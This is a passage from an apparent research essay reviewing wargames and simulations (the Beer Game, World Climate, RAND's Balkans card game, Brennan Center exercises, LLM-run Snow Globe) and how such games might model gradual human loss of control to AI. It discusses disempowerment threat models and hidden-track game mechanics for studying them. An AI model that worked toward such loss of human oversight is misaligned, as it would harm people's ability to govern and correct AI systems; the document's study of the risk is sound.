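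Removing a role changes the story for the remaining players. The designer noted that a game with only the United States and China may presuppose conflict between them, and would have preferred several major powers whose alliances could shift. Europe can have an active role. It had a part in "Optimal China", and in a game about animal farming the European Union blocked Chinese imports and later signed a deal to supply China with chip components. Whether the player in a role has anything to do depends on what the organisers make the game about.

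In their exercises, AI companies seem to bring in the public much as *The Endgame* did. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, relays an Axios report that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have been working through hypothetical scenarios. These include huge cyberattacks that their products make possible and a political revolt after a catastrophe that their models set off. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

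In the revolt scenario, the public turns on the companies because of a disaster. Wilkins also cites September 2026 polling in which 63% of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development, though the scenario's disaster had not happened. A company that rehearses only the revolt could miss a slower threat, such as a series of elections in which candidates gain a little each time by opposing it.

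### An animal welfare campaign meets a world crisis

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a session in Warsaw in September 2025, where 19 leaders of the animal movement came to test campaigns, which are slow by nature. Working mostly in pairs, they played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media. They had three hours for four rounds.

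The story began in January 2029, when China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for managing caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates launched huge campaigns against it in several African regions, but people cared more about cheap, plentiful chicken. Whenever the risk of war, unemployment or food prices rose, concerns about food security outweighed concerns about animal welfare. Political crackdowns weakened mass mobilisation, and governments facing a possible war worried more about unrest than about the protesters' cause. Some groups lost their charitable status in the United States. By the last round, China was stockpiling food and the world seemed close to a third world war.

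Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and for a short time the strike worked. Then American companies achieved AGI, the strikers became replaceable, and the government ordered their dismissal. This illustrates Kulveit and Douglas's argument about labour, except that the strikers lost their power from one round to the next.

One participant concluded that the usual strategies of social movements had "lost all potency and didn't have time to play out", and that the movement's chance to influence the future was closing fast. It helps to know who caused each event before drawing that lesson. Sentient Futures don't say, but their description allows some reasonable guesses.

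| Event in the game | Who probably decided it |
|---|---|
| American companies achieve AGI after the second round | The organisers, in the scenario |
| The United States bans cultivated meat in the first round | The American team |
| African consumers largely ignore the campaigns | The facilitator, since no team played consumers |
| A donor tries to assassinate the American president | A player in a funder role |
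| Work on welfare standards for automated farms stalls | The advocates and meat producers |

The shortage of time came mainly from the rules. A campaign that needs ten years of work can't succeed in four rounds with AGI arriving halfway through. If AI does advance at that speed, campaigners will have less time than they are used to, but this follows from the assumed speed and can be worked out without a game.

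The path towards war is harder to explain. Sentient Futures adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise, first running it unchanged and then writing an animal welfare scenario for it. Participants found it striking that both animal welfare games ended with the United States and China close to war while everyone ignored the animals. The second game was a revision of the first, so the two are hardly independent evidence. But the original exercise has led to a full world war in only a few of its 30-odd runs, so its rules don't make one inevitable. The new scenario or the players must have contributed, unless the outcomes were due to chance.

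The players caused some of their own difficulties. One of them described the animal organisations as "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had worked out a strategy beforehand. Sentient Futures acknowledge that the game's quality depended on how well participants could think like their characters. Few animal advocates probably have much practice at thinking like a president. The game was about animals, but even players who had devoted their careers to them spent many of their moves on the AI race. Sentient Futures say that next time they would make players direct more of their actions at animals.

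The stalled work on standards is the most useful part of the record for studying slow change. Advocates and meat producers had begun to define which signs of welfare the automated farms should monitor. Such standards could have affected a very large number of chickens for as long as the farms operated. They needed laws or retailer commitments to give them force, and nobody secured either. Sentient Futures report that the work lost momentum as the advocates went back to opposing and reacting to other teams. Security Nexus describes a similar preference for visible moves among security officials. The advocates had already started on the dull administrative work, so the format can't be the only reason they turned away from it.

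## Experiments and games on slow problems in other fields

The animal advocates in Warsaw may have been drawn away from slow work by playing a game at all, or only because this one had a world war looming. Other fields have long used games on slow problems. A RAND brochure lists urban planning, climate change, and drug and health policy among the subjects. But in another publication, RAND advises that the classic defence wargame, which most AI exercises resemble, is best suited to human decisions in a crisis or conflict.

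Controlled experiments are the best place to start, because the researcher knows what good play looks like and can measure how far people fall short of it.

### A supply chain with delays

MIT developed the Beer Distribution Game, usually called the Beer Game, to introduce management students to economic dynamics. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each turn stands for a week. The retailer turns over a card showing how many cases of beer customers want, ships them and orders more from the wholesaler. The wholesaler orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Beer arrives three or four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out.

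Each week, every player decides how many cases to order. A case in storage costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a customer is still waiting for costs a dollar. The four players on a team try to keep their total costs down, but they may not talk to each other. Everyone puts a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest costs wins it.

The management researcher John Sterman used the game as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), which *Management Science* published in 1989. In his version, customer demand changes only once, rising from four cases a week to eight after the fourth week.

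Most teams did very badly. On average, the factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week, although customers never ordered more than eight. A typical player fell 35 cases behind between weeks 20 and 25, and about five weeks later had 40 cases in storage. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that had well-chosen settings and used only information available to the players.

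Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players but analysed only 11 games, with 44 players, because the others contained bookkeeping errors. The players were MIT students and business executives. Dropping three-quarters of the games is less worrying here than it would normally be, because the games with the most errors also tended to have the largest swings, so the remaining players were probably slightly better than average.

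### Forgetting what is already on its way

Sterman compares the players' mistake to ordering dinner in a restaurant, still being hungry when the waiter next passes, and ordering another. He found that a short formula describes their orders fairly well:

$$O_t = \max\bigl(0,\; L_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\,P_t)\bigr)$$

Here $O_t$ is the number of cases a player orders in week $t$, $L_t$ is the demand the player expects, $S'$ is a target, $S_t$ is the player's stock minus any unfilled orders, and $P_t$ is the beer already on order. The player tries to close a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap each week and accounts for a fraction $\beta$ of the beer on order. The best value of $\beta$ is 1. The players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 were above two-thirds.

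Suppose a factory is 20 cases short and its player tries to close 65% of the gap each week. If the player ignores beer on order, as one real player with this value of $\alpha$ did, the factory orders 13 extra cases in each of the three weeks before the first delivery, so it has 39 cases coming to fill a gap of 20. A player who counted the earlier orders would order an extra 13 cases, then about 5, then about 2.

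After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe him when he showed them the real figures. They blamed customers for swings that they and their teammates had produced. Many thought a better forecast of demand would help them do better next time, but it wouldn't have stopped the over-ordering.

Time pressure and unpredictable teammates can't fully explain these mistakes. In an earlier Sterman experiment, people managed investment in a simulated economy alone, with perfect information and as much time as they liked, and made the same kinds of mistake. Ignorance about customer demand can't fully explain them either. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, told every player how likely each level of demand was, and the swings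 still grew from the retailer to the factory. A survey of such experiments, *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, suggests sharing data on stocks and sales along the chain and shortening the delays.

A game played in turns can represent slow feedback without a facilitator deciding what happens. Players of the Beer Game get through about 36 turns in 90 minutes, including the introduction, because each decision is a single number. At that speed, a game could cover ten years in monthly turns in about five hours, but turns of two and a half minutes would be too short for negotiating a treaty. Sterman avoids the problem of the last turn by telling players that the game will run for 50 weeks and stopping it at around week 36.

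The Beer Game also resembles Kulveit and Douglas's account in that nobody wants the result, yet each order looks reasonable to the person who places it. Real markets resemble the account even more closely. Sterman doesn't believe that managers in these markets forget their own orders, but in industries such as commercial construction, each firm knows its own projects and not its competitors', so nobody sees the total. Similarly, a supermarket chain knows which decisions it has handed to software but not how many the rest of the economy has.

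But players of the beer game at least know that something has gone wrong, because their record sheets show the costs. In the gradual account, the supermarket's costs would probably be falling, so that sign of trouble would be missing.

### Water in a bath

Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub dynamics*, tested the underlying skill without teammates or costs. They gave people, mostly business students, graphs of a flow into and out of something familiar, such as a bath or a bank account, and asked them to draw how the total would change. The answer follows from

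$$S(t) = S(0) + \int_0^t \bigl(I(u) - O(u)\bigr)\,du$$

where $S$ is the amount in the bath, $I$ is the flow in and $O$ is the flow out. With simple graphs this requires only addition and subtraction. For example, take a bath that holds 50 litres at the start, with someone slowly closing the tap while the drain stays open:

| Minute | Litres in | Litres out | Litres in the bath at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
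| 1 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 59 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 62 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 64 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 65 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 64 |

The flow from the tap falls throughout, but the water level keeps rising until the tap runs no faster than the drain. Many people draw the level falling as soon as the tap starts to close, because they expect it to follow the inflow. Researchers have since given similar tasks to students of engineering, medicine, biology and the humanities, with broadly the same results.

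They disagree about why. People may reason poorly about accumulation, struggle to read the graphs, or lack experience with the particular subject. The cause matters to a game designer because a clearer display would help players who misread graphs but do little for those who can't work out how a falling inflow affects a total.

### Climate pledges and a model that answers at once

The *World Climate* simulation turns the same problem into a negotiation. Players form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. The facilitator plays a senior United Nations official. Each delegation decides when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and how fast. It also sets a forest policy and decides how much money to give to a climate fund or request from it.

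The facilitator enters these pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model that runs in about a second on a laptop, and everyone sees the expected temperature in 2100. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first round of pledges always misses the 2°C target. In many sessions, global emissions peak between 2030 and 2040 and then decline slightly, and players are puzzled that atmospheric carbon dioxide keeps rising. The facilitator explains this with the bathtub analogy. Emissions were about twice the amount land and oceans removed, so a small cut only slows the rise. The delegations then negotiate again.

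Players of *World Climate* cannot ignore the model the way Parson's teams mostly did in 1995, because every round of bargaining ends with the model's result on a screen. A session also takes only an hour and a half to three hours. Much of Parson's difficulty with the long run may therefore have come from letting each team choose whether to consult its model.

Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed players before and after 39 sessions in eight countries between 2015 and 2017. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% returned surveys complete enough to use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for understanding accumulation rose from 0.33 to only 0.50. The sense of urgency rose from 0.74 to 0.79, hope from 0.61 to 0.65, and the intention to act from 0.81 to 0.85. These effects are small by the usual conventions but very unlikely to be due to chance.

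The gains were at least as large among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets. They were also similar among people who had to attend for an unrelated course, so the results don't depend on enthusiasts choosing to play a climate game.

The study had no comparison group, which weakens its most striking result. Players who began in the lowest third for urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while those in the highest third slipped from 0.88 to 0.87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues explain that people who are already very concerned have little room to become more so. But some people score unusually low on any survey by chance and would score higher the next time without playing. The researchers acknowledge that answering the first survey may also have made players pay more attention to its subjects. Several of the researchers ran sessions themselves.

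*Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in Britain with a different climate game. Some people played a choose-your-own-story game about the future climate, and others played an unrelated game. Of those who played the climate game, 72% said they had imagined their future selves, compared with 49% of the others. The climate game's players also felt more empathy, anxiety, guilt and helplessness. This suggests that a game about a slow problem can stir strong feelings without including a war.

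However, players who feel more strongly about a problem don't necessarily understand it better. In *World Climate*, players who became more hopeful or felt more urgency also tended to report a stronger intention to act, but learning about accumulation had no clear connection with either urgency or intention.

### Teaching people and predicting governments

*World Climate* is not a forecast of climate policy. C-ROADS can estimate the warming that would follow from a given set of emissions, and its estimates are credible because it closely reproduces records going back to 1850 and the projections of much larger models. But it can't predict which emissions governments will choose. In the game, the players make those choices, and most of them are students.

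Rooney-Varga and colleagues remark that first-round pledges often look like the ones countries made under the Paris Agreement, with warming of about 3.3°C. The likeness is less impressive because players receive briefing notes on each country's negotiating goals and public opinion. Later rounds are an even worse guide to real pledges, because by then the facilitator has challenged the players to reach the target and shown them how far away they are. Players also face no voters or oil companies that could punish them for pledging more.

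*World Climate* also assumes that pledges are carried out in full. When the Indian delegation pledges a path for its emissions, that path goes straight into the model, with no parliament to amend it or power company to miss the deadline. Even a very good climate model doesn't make up for leaving out implementation, which Parson's exercise also omitted.

### Russian influence in three-month and one-year turns

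*Gaming Gray Zone Tactics* (Wasser, Oberholtzer and colleagues, RAND, 2019) describes a game about competition between Russia and the West in the Balkans, a slow problem for which the researchers had no such model. "Gray zone" tactics are ambiguous actions, such as disinformation or secret funding for a political party, that mostly aim at public opinion and are meant to avoid provoking a war.

The team began with largely free-form games, in which players argued about whether an action would work and an umpire set the odds. The choice of targets and tactics overwhelmed players. Umpires ruled inconsistently, sometimes within a single game, and struggled to keep track of actions in several places over time. The team next tried a partly structured version, which still had some of these faults, and then wrote a card game with fixed rules. In the card game, a Russian team picks three of ten Balkan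 countries to target, and a European and an American team try to stop it.

The game uses two turn lengths at once. Players put some cards on a track with three-month turns and others on a track with one-year turns. A team can respond to a scandal on the short track while its cultural exchanges or media campaign continue on the long one. Partial successes add up, so several years of propaganda can change a country's outlook even if no single year does. Some cards only make later ones more likely to succeed, such as collecting compromising material on a journalist before trying to discredit them.

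The rules also include some bureaucratic inertia, since teams can change their long-term plans only at set times. Unrest can break out in a badly governed and divided country without any team starting it, which is rare in the AI games.

Each country has four scores, from −2 to +2:

| Score | What it represents | Where the starting value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Support among the public and elites for Russian or Western policies | Opinion polls, cultural ties, membership of Western institutions, ratings of democracy |
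| Governance | Whether public institutions can provide basic services and order | Ratings of corruption, stability and the rule of law |
| Economic dependence | How much the economy relies on Russia | Trade figures and Russian investment |
| Media freedom | Whether journalists can report without pressure from the state | Ratings of press freedom |

Public opinion is thus part of a number that every team can see and wants to change, instead of something the facilitator mentions if there is time. An action's basic chance of success ranges from 5% to 40%, depending on the scores and on what the team did before. Suppose a yearly campaign has a 20% chance each time. Leaving aside partial successes, the chance that it works at least once in three years is

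$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

and in ten years it is 89%. Games rarely covered more than three years. Persistent, low-odds effort therefore had less time to pay off than it would in a real contest, and Wasser and colleagues say the short span limited what they could learn about long-term competition. They suggest a version with longer turns.

Slow change in this game nearly always results from a player's choice. If Balkan voters drift towards Moscow, it is usually because someone played a card. In a later talk on the design, Pettyjohn and Wasser (2020) argued that it is more useful to think of the gray zone as a tactic than as a phase of conflict. That makes sense for Russia, but a tactic is something an actor chooses. A game built this way could show a company deliberately capturing its regulator, but would struggle to show a regulator that simply got used to the company's software.

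Wasser and colleagues say the rules agree with published research and with the experts who played, but they don't claim the rules are correct. They warn players at the beginning and end not to treat outcomes as predictions, because the real odds are very uncertain and errors can compound. RAND's companion report, *Competing in the Gray Zone*, combines lessons from the games with a larger body of research, so it is hard to say what the card game contributed by itself.

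RAND has also sold the public a strategy game that covers "five years of defense planning in four hours", according to one of its designers, quoted in *A Think Tank Just Created a Board Game*. Public opinion is one of the limits on what the American player can do.

### A presidency that dismantles its limits

In May and June 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal and policy institute in New York, held five exercises on the erosion of American democracy. According to the center's *The Democracy Futures Project*, the exercises started from an authoritarian candidate winning the presidency. The organisers based the president's actions on Donald Trump's public statements about a second term. They made no prediction about the election, which Trump won that November.

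The 175 participants came from both parties and included former cabinet secretaries, governors, members of Congress, retired generals and admirals, and union and religious leaders. Many had held senior posts under Trump or an earlier president, so the people playing officials had far more experience of government than most players of *Intelligence Rising*.

One of the organisers, writing in The Bulwark, begins by describing a situation that could come from Kulveit and Douglas, in which the core institutions of American democracy look unchanged from the outside while the norms inside them are breaking down. The exercises seem to have reached this state through orders and dismissals. According to a press report quoted by Swanson (2024), the president in one exercise wanted to use troops inside the country, and senior officers resisted. He fired the joint chiefs of staff, replaced them with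 officers who would obey, and took control of the National Guard. A participant concluded that deploying the military at home could be one of the fastest levers available to an authoritarian president.

The exercise represents institutional decline as a series of decision points, which suits its threat model. If the danger is a president who intends to remove the limits on his power, the important events are orders, and a role-play is a reasonable way to find out who would refuse them. It would be much less suitable for a decline in which the joint chiefs kept their jobs and gradually stopped disagreeing with a planning system.

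The main finding, in the Brennan Center's words, was that the president had "a structural advantage" over lawful efforts to restrain him. Former officials are well placed to judge that, and the presidency does have large powers. But the premise contributed to the result by pitting a president willing to abuse his office against opponents who kept to the law. The president would have had a further advantage if orders took effect as quickly as they do in most games while lawsuits took as long as they do in reality.

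One could now compare the exercises with events since January 2025. Any match would be hard to interpret, because the organisers based the president's plans on what Trump had said he would do. Correct predictions of how judges, governors and generals responded would be better evidence for the method.

The organisers were more interested in preparation than in forecasting. One of them says in The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring* that the exercises were also meant to find strategies that could counter autocratic threats. The Brennan Center points to existing safeguards that few people may understand. A list of such safeguards can be useful even if the scenario never happens.

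### Carbon has equations and legitimacy does not

Some of what these games do carries over easily to AI. Chips, electricity and computing power are physical quantities that people can count. The number of tasks that AI systems perform is harder to define, but it also accumulates like water in a bath. Suppose organisations in an invented country hand 400 tasks a month to AI systems and take 100 back. If the players pass a law that halves the handovers to 200, the total still rises by 100 tasks a month, just as carbon dioxide keeps rising after the first round of climate pledges. The players may expect the problem to shrink, but a facilitator could show them on a screen in seconds that it is still growing.

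A designer can't use the equations to work out the effect of the law. C-ROADS works because carbon obeys known physical rules. Every tonne that leaves the air goes into the sea, the soil or living things, and scientists can check their calculations against more than 150 years of records. Legitimacy isn't conserved, so a government can lose half of it in a week without anyone else gaining it. There is also no agreed unit for how much a culture still serves the people in it, so a designer can't check a rule about cultural drift the way scientists check one about carbon.

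In the Balkans game, Wasser's team used polls and published ratings to set a defensible starting score for each country. They relied on a thinner collection of past cases and on expert judgement to decide how much a media campaign changes that score. Designers of an AI game would have even less evidence, since there are no past cases of a society in which machines do most of the work.

Both games let players question the assumptions. Users of C-ROADS can change how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and the Balkans players could argue that a card's odds were wrong and have the umpires correct them on the spot. An AI game could likewise let players set how strongly competition pushes firms to delegate, then run the same decade at Davidson's value and at Kulveit's. Measurements rule out many of the possible climate settings, whereas both delegation values would still be plausible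 when the AI game ended. But players would have seen how much the result depended on which value they used.

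## Attempts to build gradual loss of control into games

As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to have published results from a game, workshop or simulation explicitly about gradual disempowerment or cultural change caused by AI. The closest work is workshops on jobs and the economy. Some other games cover one part of the problem, such as delays.

### Workshops set in 2030

The Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes the closest match, a two-day workshop in Washington in July 2026. The Partnership, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with civil-society groups, ran it with the Windfall Trust, which studies how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. Forty-six people from AI laboratories, unions, civil society and international organisations considered two versions of 2030. In the "Slow" future, AI keeps improving but disruption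 is gradual, so people work fewer hours than they want or earn unpredictable amounts. In the "Fast" future, jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear. Small groups looked for measures worth taking in 2026 in either future, and voted on them.

This was a planning workshop, without turns or opposing teams, but its groups disagreed about how to respond to slow change. Some wanted triggers that would automatically start a response, such as more generous unemployment insurance. Others answered that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to.

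The other disagreement came up in discussions of AI's global effects, where participants most strongly resisted pausing deployed AI agents to review their actions. They thought it more sensible to address risks before deployment than to withdraw systems afterwards. They were already expecting lock-in, years before anyone needed to reverse a deployment. About a third of those at the workshop worked in industry, though, and may have had other reasons to dislike a pause.

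The workshop's slow future is also its milder one. "Slow Burn", one of five scenarios in the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), likewise combines slowing AI progress with limited adoption and less disruption than people expected. Kulveit and Douglas worry about very capable AI whose social effects build up slowly and are pleasant at first. Participants who have to choose between a slow, mild future and a fast, severe one will never discuss that possibility.

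The Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes an earlier workshop that gave more than 40 economists, technologists and policy experts a single scenario for 2030. Economic growth had nearly doubled, but underemployment had risen from 8% to 14% and had reached college graduates. The participants predicted more unrest, fewer births and insufficient retraining. The fall in births is one of the few cultural changes in this work. Policy in Practice, a British company working on benefits policy, attended a Windfall event where AI engineers thought the 2030 scenario was too modest.

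### Choosing what to count

A designer turning one of these scenarios into a game has to decide what changes if nobody acts, who can see the change, whether players can undo it and who chooses the numbers. The simplest device is a track that gets worse by itself, as the stability track in *Intelligence Rising* tends to. But stability may be the wrong thing to count. Kulveit and Douglas describe a less extreme version of their scenario, "relative disempowerment", in which labour's share of the economy falls towards zero, but growth hides the shift and people stay well off through investments or government payments.

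Suppose an economy grows by about 11% or 12% a year while AI takes over the work:

| Year | Size of the economy | Workers' share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 5 | 170 | 42% | 71 |
| 10 | 300 | 25% | 75 |
| 15 | 520 | 12% | 62 |

Players who see only wages get good news for ten years. By the time wages have clearly begun to fall, workers' share of the economy has fallen to an eighth, though total wages are still higher than when the game began.

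A facilitator could brief everyone on growth and wages, but reveal labour's share of income only to a team that uses an action to find out. People's share of decisions would be a more realistic hidden track, because statistics offices publish labour's share of income but there is no comparable official figure for decisions. To make the change hard to undo, the designer could also make new taxes on AI companies harder to pass as labour's share falls. Kulveit and Douglas expect the economy and politics to weaken together in this way.

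Whoever sets the pace of such a track largely determines the outcome. For example, the designers of the New Consensus' *Policy Laboratory*, an online economic simulation project, assume that AI permanently replaces 25% of all workers over five years, starting with 2% in the first year and reaching 8% in the fifth. They also assume that the government sticks to its usual tools and that ownership of the economy doesn't change. They conclude that normal capitalism offers no way to recover, but most of that conclusion follows from their assumption that the replacement is permanent. The exact figures are still to come from a simulation of a million households.

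Jedlička similarly complains that the gradual accounts themselves assume AI progress continues without interruption. A track that rises every turn builds in the same assumption. A designer could have a die roll decide whether progress stalls for a year, or let strikes and lost elections slow the track. Players could then at least find out whether resistance has any cumulative effect.

### Running a model between turns

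A designer could take the pace from an economic model instead of inventing it, much as *World Climate* uses C-ROADS. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, describes a suitable model. In it, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030, which raises productivity and sends displaced workers to look for work in other occupations. The user supplies a path for AI's capabilities, and the model calculates GDP, wages, unemployment and labour's share of income. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a point to unemployment. The paper also includes "substantial" and "extreme" scenarios.

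No published game seems to use this model yet. It would let the economy change even when no player acts, and everyone could see the results on a screen. But someone would still have to choose how much each of the players' laws slowed automation. The model also stops in 2030 and covers only the economy, so it can't be used to work out whether voters still influence the tax office.

Players can also build the model themselves. At the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston in October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters received three scenarios of advancing AI. According to the *Conference Report*, Convergence Analysis and Metaculus hosted the event, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. Participants worked out which causes led to which economic results, then used their models to predict figures for 2030 under the third scenario. They therefore chose the numbers themselves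 and had to defend them to one another, which is an improvement on having a facilitator decide alone.

The choice of what to model still matters. The *Conference Report* lists institutional inertia, restrictive regulation and slow adoption among the barriers to growth. For someone worried about gradual loss of control, that inertia is also partly a protection, but a model whose main output is productivity doesn't measure that benefit.

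### Skipping years

Jumping ahead in time takes less work than building a model. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise by the Brussels think tank CEPS in which 21 experts imagined Europe's research and labour markets in 2045. They connected world politics with changes in the workplace, arrived at two futures and reasoned backwards from them. Twenty years is long enough for nearly every slow process to unfold. However, the people writing the future decide everything that changes during the jump, and nobody can object halfway through.

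Reasoning backwards can also favour particular futures. RAND (2025) describes a June 2024 workshop, held with the Long Run Institute, that combined backcasting with lessons from history. RAND calls backcasting an explicitly normative method for exploring hopeful outcomes. It is a good way to look for a route to a future people want, but participants who start from a happy 2045 are unlikely to discover how a comfortable society could lose control along the way.

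A jump forward in time can also take options away from players. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, the open-weight competitor in the second turn eliminated the leverage the government had in the first, and the officials had no say in that change. A game about slow change could remove skills in the same way. Players who let software make a hospital's diagnoses in 2030 could learn in 2040 that the hospital has almost no doctors left who can diagnose patients.

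The designer can also start the game after most of the delegation has happened. *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), by the American nonprofit Fathom, describes an exercise at a three-day conference in which participants had to respond to AI that could effectively replace every job by 2030. Fathom says participants arrived thinking about unemployment insurance, basic income and retraining, and left questioning what human participation in the economy is for. Kulveit and Douglas want people to ask a very similar question, and changing the starting point seems to have been enough to prompt it. However, the evidence is thin, because Fathom gives the exercise only two sentences and doesn't say how it judged the change.

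Players in a game that starts late cannot prevent the loss of control, because they inherit other people's choices, but the game could test whether they can reverse it. They might take over a benefits office where AI writes every ruling and be ordered to put people back in charge within two years. They would have to find staff, pay for them, and explain to claimants why a decision now takes six weeks. Some teams would probably leave the software in place, as the participants in Washington preferred to do with AI agents. The organisers could then ask those teams what would have changed their minds.

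Repeated sessions would let players make the early choices themselves. A group could meet once a month, with the scenario advancing three years between meetings, and face the consequences of its earlier decisions. No AI exercise on record seems to have done this with the same players. It would be hard to arrange with senior officials, who are reluctant to give up even one afternoon.

### A public with more than three members

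In *The Endgame*, three people played "The Public". *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who watched them, suggests giving the role to a large group of spectators who could vote in elections, control small amounts of money, and start companies or protest groups. Firms and governments would have to keep them happy. The paper also borrows an idea from *Watch the Skies!*, a game for large groups in which one player runs the world's news network and writes hourly bulletins from interviews with the others. This takes some of the narration away from the facilitator, but the journalist will also prefer dramatic events, such as coups, to gradual changes, such as new office routines.

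The designer hoped to test a new version in 2026 but doesn't seem to have published any results. Votes and protests are still deliberate acts, but a crowd could also act out something closer to slow change. For example, 60 spectators could each use a phone to run a small invented business. Every round, they would choose whether to check their AI system's decisions. Those who check would complete three jobs instead of five, and each choice would carry over to the next round unless the spectator changed it. The facilitator would announce how many jobs were done but not how many people were still checking.

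Even if nobody touches their phone, the share of unchecked decisions grows because new businesses join with checking switched off. Players could reverse this at any time, but they would have to give something up. The game couldn't show how strong competition really is, because the designer would have chosen the numbers three and five. But it would show how real people respond to a given amount of pressure, which no AI game appears to have measured.

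### Orders that take effect late

Delays are easy to add to a game, and the Beer Game shows how much trouble they can cause. RAND's game about the Balkans placed a similar constraint on policy by letting teams change their long-term plans only at set times. A delay can matter as much as the policy itself, but the published accounts of AI games contain few comparable rules.

In the invented country where AI's share of decisions starts at 10%, suppose players pass a law in year four, when the share has reached 55%. The table shows the share in year eight.

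| Effect of the law | If it takes effect at once | If it takes effect two years later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% |
| Halves the growth rate | 80% | 88% |
| Turns growth into an equally fast decline | 10% | 55% |

A two-year delay removes about three-fifths of what the weaker law would have achieved by year eight. With the stronger law, the country only gets back to where it was on the day of the vote.

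In the American discussions at the Partnership on AI's workshop, participants favoured expanding existing programmes such as Medicare and Social Security, in case the "Fast" future left no time to set up new ones. They also discussed why the United States had still not carried out reforms to unemployment insurance that people agreed were necessary. A game could include these constraints by giving each order a delay, with shorter delays for changes to existing programmes. Players should probably know that delays exist but not how long each will last, because ministers rarely know that either.

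### Letting a language model narrate

Tracking crowds, delays and several hidden numbers is a lot of work for a facilitator, and a language model could do part of it. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) describe Snow Globe, a program they built at IQT Labs, part of the investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies. It has three kinds of agent. The "control" runs the game, as a facilitator would. Each "player" has a persona, a short written description of its character and goals. A "team" collects its members' answers and has a leader combine them into one.

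All of them work from a "history", an ordered text record of what has happened so far. On each move, the program sends every player the history and their persona, and asks what they would do. It then sends all the plans to the control, with instructions to combine them into a story of the next month. The user can change "month" to "year" or "decade", and people can take over any role through a web page.

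Hogan and Brennen point out that important events often have no leader behind them, so a referee who only works out the results of players' orders will miss many of them. They therefore added "Include unexpected consequences" to the model's instructions. In their sample game, two invented countries dispute a province, and the model adds defections by local leaders, threats of sanctions and ethnic tension in other regions. These are all events that would make the news. Slow change consists largely of expected consequences, so the designer of a game about it would need to ask for those, perhaps sector by sector and with no surprises allowed.

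The history is also a weak point because it is stored as prose. Hogan and Brennen report that narration errors are usually repetition from one move to the next or plans that no player made. They regard invention as essential, since a model has to make things up to run a game. But if a benefits office hands over half its rulings in the second move, the fifth move has to build on that change. It would be safer to keep every quantity in a spreadsheet and have the model write the briefing from it.

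Simulated games take little time, so users can run them many times. Hogan and Brennen gave the leaders of the two invented countries either a "dove" persona, which wanted to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk" persona, which would accept war to get what it wanted. They ran 20 games with each pairing, and each game consisted of a single one-year move. Armed conflict broke out in one game with two doves, four with one of each and 14 with two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but 14 is clearly higher. Hogan and Brennen advise against relying heavily on the raw probabilities.

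More runs would make those figures more precise but not more accurate, because the figures measure how a particular model tells stories. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, an article in the CIA's journal, found that a small model often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when that contradicted its persona, and that a larger model did so less. Someone who used the small model to study a decade of AI adoption might find that every dispute between unions and employers ended in talks, even over a thousand runs.

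The same article gives a reason for caution about simulated populations. Its team surveyed people about what they wanted from an AI assistant, built each of them a personalised one, and was surprised to find that the assistants all behaved much alike. A simulated public of ten thousand such personas could end up sharing one opinion and leave out the few stubborn people who can matter a great deal to whether a culture changes. The game designer who watched *The Endgame* also doubted that 50 copies of an AI agent could replace 50 people who aren't entirely rational.

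Brennan and colleagues may have recorded a little economic delegation without looking for it. In April 2025, six people played a geopolitical game, each with an AI assistant. All six used their assistants often and were generally open to the advice. They asked for facts and explanations, compared courses of action, and had the assistants help write their recommendations. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but only one player, the most experienced at writing prompts, asked for its sources and reasoning. The sample was very small, and heavy use is unsurprising in a game about working with AI. Still, an exercise about gradual loss of control could give every team an assistant and count how often players check its answers.

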